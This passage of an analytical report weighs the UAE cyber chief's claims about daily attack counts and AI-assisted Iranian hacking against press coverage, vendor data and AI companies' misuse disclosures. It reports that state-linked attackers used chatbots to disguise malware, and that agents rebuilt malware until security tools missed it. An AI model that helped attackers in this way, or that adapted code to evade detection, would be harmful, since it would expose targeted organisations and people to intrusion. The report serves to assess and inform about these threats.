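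The four news reports that give the figure of 40 don't name any of the groups or describe technical evidence for either label. Al Kuwaiti may have good reasons for withholding evidence, since publishing it could show attackers how investigators found them. Without it, outsiders can't tell how many of the 40 work for Iran or how many are organisations.

Handala, an Iran-linked group, claimed in April that it had broken into three Dubai government bodies, destroyed 6 petabytes of data and taken 149 terabytes of classified documents, according to IntelliNews' *Kuwait launches government-wide 'Cyber Shield' against rising cyber threats*. Copying the documents would take about two weeks over a constant one-gigabit-per-second connection, which is possible but would have given a victim plenty of time to notice. Because a group like this gains from exaggerating, the claim is weak evidence of the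 damage, though it is better evidence that somebody wanted the public to believe Iran's supporters had hit Dubai.

### Attacks during Iran's internet shutdown

Al Kuwaiti has had to explain how Iran could attack while its internet services were suspended. In September he told Dubai Eye 103.8 that Iran and the IRGC had worked through affiliates and infrastructure they had built beforehand. In November he also cited the "autonomous systems" that Ali reported. This explanation fits his April description of networks that operate worldwide from cloud servers under assumed identities.

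The explanation is technically plausible. Programs on rented servers abroad would keep running, and affiliates outside Iran could still log in to those servers to direct attacks.

The same arrangement makes it harder to prove who is responsible. Investigators who trace an attack to a rented server still need to learn who controlled it. Attackers with no connection to Iran would also have carried on, so the fact that attacks continued does not point to Iran in particular.

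## How outside observers have treated the figures and the AI claims

Many journalists and security firms repeat the council's daily figures as background to other subjects. Others have pointed out what the council omits, or have published their own data that help to assess its claims. No outside audit of the totals is known.

### Repeating the figures

Hancock (2026), in *From missiles to malware*, a Fortune article on the Gulf's digital defences, wrote that daily attempted cyberattacks on the UAE had risen from roughly 200,000 to as many as 700,000. Both numbers match figures Al Kuwaiti had given, but Hancock named no source. Khaleej Times' *Middle East cyber threats surge as UAE emerges as a global model* (2026) did much the same in February, opening with 200,000 attempts a day before turning to the security methods UAE companies were adopting.

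Some outside observers have changed the figures or what they describe when repeating them. On 2 April Everbridge (2026), which sells emergency-management software, wrote that the daily volume had "reportedly" tripled to as many as 700,000. Al Kuwaiti had described a tripling from 200,000 to 600,000; 700,000 would be three and a half times the starting figure. Mark0's blog post *Middle East Cyber Battle Field Broadens*, which summarises a Dark Reading article, described attempts as "nearly 800,000 incidents daily". Before the war the council had confirmed only two or three incidents a day.

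Security vendors have an obvious reason to repeat the numbers, since a large official figure helps them sell their products and they don't have to measure anything themselves. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, cited the rise to between 600,000 and 800,000 attempts, then described a chain of events from unpatched software to data-wiping malware, noting at each step how its product might have helped. It estimated 14 days of downtime and a loss of $5 million, but named no victim and did not explain the estimates. They seem to describe a generic scenario, especially since the council said that defenders had thwarted the attacks.

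### The announcement of 21 February

A week before the war began, the council announced that it had thwarted organised cyberattacks "with a terrorist nature" against digital infrastructure and vital sectors. Khaleej Times ran the state news agency's text as *UAE foils organised terrorist cyberattack targeting vital sectors* (2026), which listed attempts to breach networks, deploy ransomware and run phishing campaigns against national platforms. The council also said the attackers had used AI to develop "sophisticated offensive tools", and called this a "qualitative shift" in the methods of terrorist groups.

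Several news organisations noted that the UAE's announcement that it had foiled cyberattacks gave few details. *UAE says it foiled a wave of cyberattacks on vital sectors* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, said the authorities had not disclosed how many attacks there were, exactly when they happened or which groups were involved. The Express Tribune's *UAE foils cyber-attacks targeting key sectors* (2026), which used Reuters material, also noted that the state agency had not said who was to blame. The Media Line's *UAE Says It Foiled Cyber Attacks Targeting Digital Infrastructure and Vital Sectors* (2026) added that officials had not described the targeted systems. Greig, in *UAE claims it stopped ‘terrorist’ ransomware attack*, reported that the council did not respond to a request for comment from The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

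Some of the same reporters also added their own inferences. Greig wrote that the country had stopped "a ransomware attack this weekend", although the council had described several kinds of attempt and given no date for them. He also recalled that US agencies had accused Iran in 2024 of working with ransomware gangs against several countries, including the UAE. The Express Tribune wrote in its subheading that most threats were "state-linked", based on Al Kuwaiti's figure of 71.4% for the share of tracked groups that were. This context is useful, but it encourages readers to blame Iran for attacks that the council had blamed on unnamed terrorists.

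Journalists also made the AI claim sound bigger. Bloomberg called the attacks "AI-backed", The Express Tribune "AI-driven" and The National "AI-powered". The council had claimed only that attackers used AI to develop their tools. Ransomware written with a chatbot's help runs like any other ransomware, and the attack itself need not involve AI. The council did not explain how it knew that AI had been involved.

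Secrecy can protect the defenders' methods, but that does little to explain why the council withheld the number of attacks or the month they happened.

Hancock reported a similar announcement in early July. The council said it had thwarted a wave of sophisticated attacks on the financial sector the week before, and again said that criminals were increasingly using AI to develop more advanced techniques.

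### High volume, often low impact

Everbridge qualified the wartime figures by describing most of the activity as "high-volume and often low-impact". It expected wipers and other destructive attacks to be less frequent than phishing, fraud, disinformation, DDoS and password theft. Rapid7, another security firm, similarly said early in the conflict that much of the visible activity by groups associated with Iran consisted of defacements, DDoS, phishing and probing, with limited immediate effect on operations.

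Everbridge warned, however, that a sustained volume of attempts could overwhelm the analysts who read security alerts, so that they miss a targeted intrusion. On that view, 600,000 attempts a day matter even if nearly all of them fail, because they make the few serious ones harder to find.

AI may mainly be adding to the volume of attacks. daily.dev's *Middle East cyber battle field broadens*, which summarises the same Dark Reading article as Mark0, reports that AI helps attackers write more convincing phishing messages and probe systems automatically, without necessarily making them more sophisticated. It also describes a shift from hacktivists boasting about DDoS attacks to more serious attempts to break into finance, telecoms, aviation and energy companies. These claims are compatible, since attackers can choose more important targets without using more advanced methods. Mark0 adds that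 defenders in the region have become better at detecting attacks, which would by itself raise the number of attacks counted.

### Mastercard's 47 attacks a day

Mastercard's *UAE Cyber Threat Landscape Analysis* (2026) reports about 17,000 attacks in 2025, or about 47 a day. Al Kuwaiti's rate of 200,000 a day would amount to 73 million over the year, about 4,300 times as many.

Mastercard does not define an attack, and it credits the number to the *State of the UAE Cybersecurity Report 2025*, so the count may not be its own. But Mastercard's own data suggest a similar scale. Its quarterly counts of malware attacks add up to 7,788, and malware makes up 53% of the attack methods it lists. If that share holds for all attacks, there were about 14,700 in the year.

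Mastercard's count of 47 attacks a day and the count of about 200,000 a day could both be accurate. Mastercard says it relied on publicly available information, and organisations don't publish a notice each time a firewall blocks a probe, so its count probably covers reported attacks or whole campaigns. If each of the 47 attacks left about 4,300 entries in security logs, as one mass phishing email could, there would be about 200,000 entries a day.

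Mastercard also gives a share for AI, which the council's totals lack. "Weaponized AI" is second on its list of attack vectors with 12%, behind ransomware with 15%, and "agentic AI attack" accounts for another 6%. Mastercard does not define these categories either, and they seem to overlap with others. An analyst could classify a chatbot-written phishing email aimed at a particular person as either weaponised AI or spear phishing. The shares are some evidence that AI was already part of attacks on the UAE before the war, but the categories are too vague to show how large a part. Mastercard, too, sells security services, which it advertises at the end of the document.

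### The rise after the war began

Others also reported a wartime increase in cyberattacks. The rise in the headline of Security Boulevard's *Cyberattacks Spike 245% in the Two Weeks After the Start of War* (2026) would put attacks at almost three and a half times their earlier level, slightly more than the tripling Al Kuwaiti reported, but it is not specific to the UAE. ASIS International's *Cyberattack Activity Linked to the Middle East Increases* reports that the security firm NCC Group found hacktivism related to the war had grown in volume and geographic reach and involved a wider variety of groups. Saudi Arabia and Qatar also had large spikes, according to daily.dev.

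The National's *Iranian cyber attacks move from disruptive to complex threats in Gulf* (2026) set his figures beside the findings of security firms. Those findings support his claim that attacks rose, but they don't confirm that the UAE faced 600,000 a day, because each firm monitors different networks and counts attacks differently.

### What AI companies have seen Iranian users do

AI companies can check Al Kuwaiti's claim that attackers are using AI, because a company that runs a chatbot can see what an attacker asked for. The council can't settle this from its attack logs, since a defender sees the phishing email or malware only when it arrives.

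OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the tool Al Kuwaiti named in April 2026. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) describes how the company banned five accounts that had produced a small number of tweets and articles for known Iranian influence operations. *STORM-2035* (2025), published four months later, describes users who used Persian prompts to generate short political comments in English and Spanish, which accounts posing as residents of the target countries then posted on X. These cases predate the war and concern propaganda about other countries, not attacks on UAE networks. They neither confirm nor refute Al Kuwaiti's claim that state-linked hackers used ChatGPT against the UAE.

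Google's evidence is closer to what he described. The company has tracked APT42, a hacking group with suspected ties to the IRGC. In late 2025 the group used AI models to search for official email addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. By September 2026 it was also using them to help develop attack infrastructure and to experiment with reverse-engineering software licensing systems, as Ynetnews' *Google* reported. This is good evidence that Iranian state hackers use chatbots for technical work as well as text, but it does not show that they used the results against the UAE.

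Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found a wider range of Iranian users. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Three state-aligned propaganda bodies used Claude to plan campaigns, one of which attributed false claims about the war to Western research institutes. Two units with ties to Iran's security agencies built tools to identify and monitor Iranians, including a browser extension disguised as a prayer-times app. Another user profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, and separately altered an existing password-stealing tool to make it harder to recognise as malware.

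That last case resembles Al Kuwaiti's claim that hackers write malicious code with AI, though it involved disguising a tool rather than writing a wiper. Anthropic also linked, with high confidence, an influence operation against the Muslim Brotherhood to UAE government officials, so its findings involve governments on both sides of the Gulf.

These findings can't rule out Iranian use of AI against the UAE. Each company sees only activity on its own service, and Anthropic chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones. Attackers can also run freely available models on their own or stolen computers, where no AI company can monitor them. Ynetnews reports that Google caught a Chinese espionage group running such models in its victims' cloud accounts.

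The threat intelligence firm Recorded Future (2026) judged that AI had "almost certainly" increased the speed, scale and effectiveness of Iranian operations between January and June 2026. This supports Al Kuwaiti's general point, but the judgement covers influence operations and other activities as well as hacking.

### New capabilities or faster routine work

Outside assessments of how attackers use AI changed over the year in which Al Kuwaiti was sharpening his warnings. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster", without gaining novel offensive capability from OpenAI's models. A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had gone beyond productivity gains and were using malware in real operations that used AI to change its behaviour while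 running.

By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing a move towards "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. Google has also announced the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google's discovery may have prevented this. Google did not link the exploit to Iran, but the finding makes Al Kuwaiti's November claim about previously unknown flaws more plausible.

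Most of what attackers do with AI still looks familiar. The security firm Sophos (2026) described evidence of entirely novel attack types as "limited rather than absent". Anthropic found no operation that depended on a wholly new technique. The attackers relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, but AI did much of the work that once needed a team. Even with old methods, an attacker who can target dozens of organisations at once is a bigger threat than one who can manage two or three.

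Anthropic's cases also support Al Kuwaiti's claim that AI-powered attacks involve less human direction, of which he has given almost no examples himself. In most of the cyber operations Anthropic described, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen material. A Russian espionage group set up agents that checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. A French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14.

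Anthropic therefore concluded that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack. This is consistent with Al Kuwaiti's remark at the Hili Forum that it is difficult to tell a state from an individual. It also weakens any argument that an attack on the UAE must have come from Iran because it was sophisticated.

ASIS International's *Attackers Increasingly Use AI To Target Trust, CrowdStrike Finds* reports another figure that seems to support Al Kuwaiti. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, attacks by hackers using AI increased 89% during 2025. The increase alone doesn't show how common such attacks are. If they had grown from 1% of all attacks to 1.9%, that would be a 90% increase, but more than 98% of attacks would still not use AI.

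### "65% faster"

Help AG, the cybersecurity arm of the UAE telecoms operator e&, has published one of the few local findings about AI's effect. Hancock reported the company's claims that AI let attackers complete attacks 65% faster than before in the first quarter of 2026, and that some did damage less than 40 hours after first getting in. The article does not give the number of attacks, the comparison period or how Help AG separated AI's effect from other causes.

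Even the percentage is ambiguous. An attack that used to take 100 hours would take 35 if the 65% is a reduction in time, but about 61 if it is an increase in speed.

Help AG's number may not be local either. CrowdStrike reported that in 2025 intruders worldwide took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to another. A summary on the website dearhueman describes this as "down 65% from 2024", but CrowdStrike's average for 2024 was 48 minutes, so the time fell by about 40% and the speed rose by about 65%. Help AG was measuring something different, and the match may be a coincidence. But Help AG also referred to "global research" and may have taken the figure from there, which would make it weak evidence about the UAE. Help AG also has a commercial interest, and its acting chief executive cited the findings to argue that cybersecurity must now operate "at machine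 speed".

Attackers can also be fast without AI. Security Boulevard describes an attack on 11 March in which intruders hit devices within three hours. They used no malware, but took over one administrator account and created another with full powers. Researchers at the security firm Palo Alto Networks saw this as part of a shift by Iranian hackers from custom wipers to misusing a victim's own administrative tools. Al Kuwaiti has warned about "AI-driven wiper attacks", but an attacker who can erase data with the victim's own tools has little need for AI to write a wiper.
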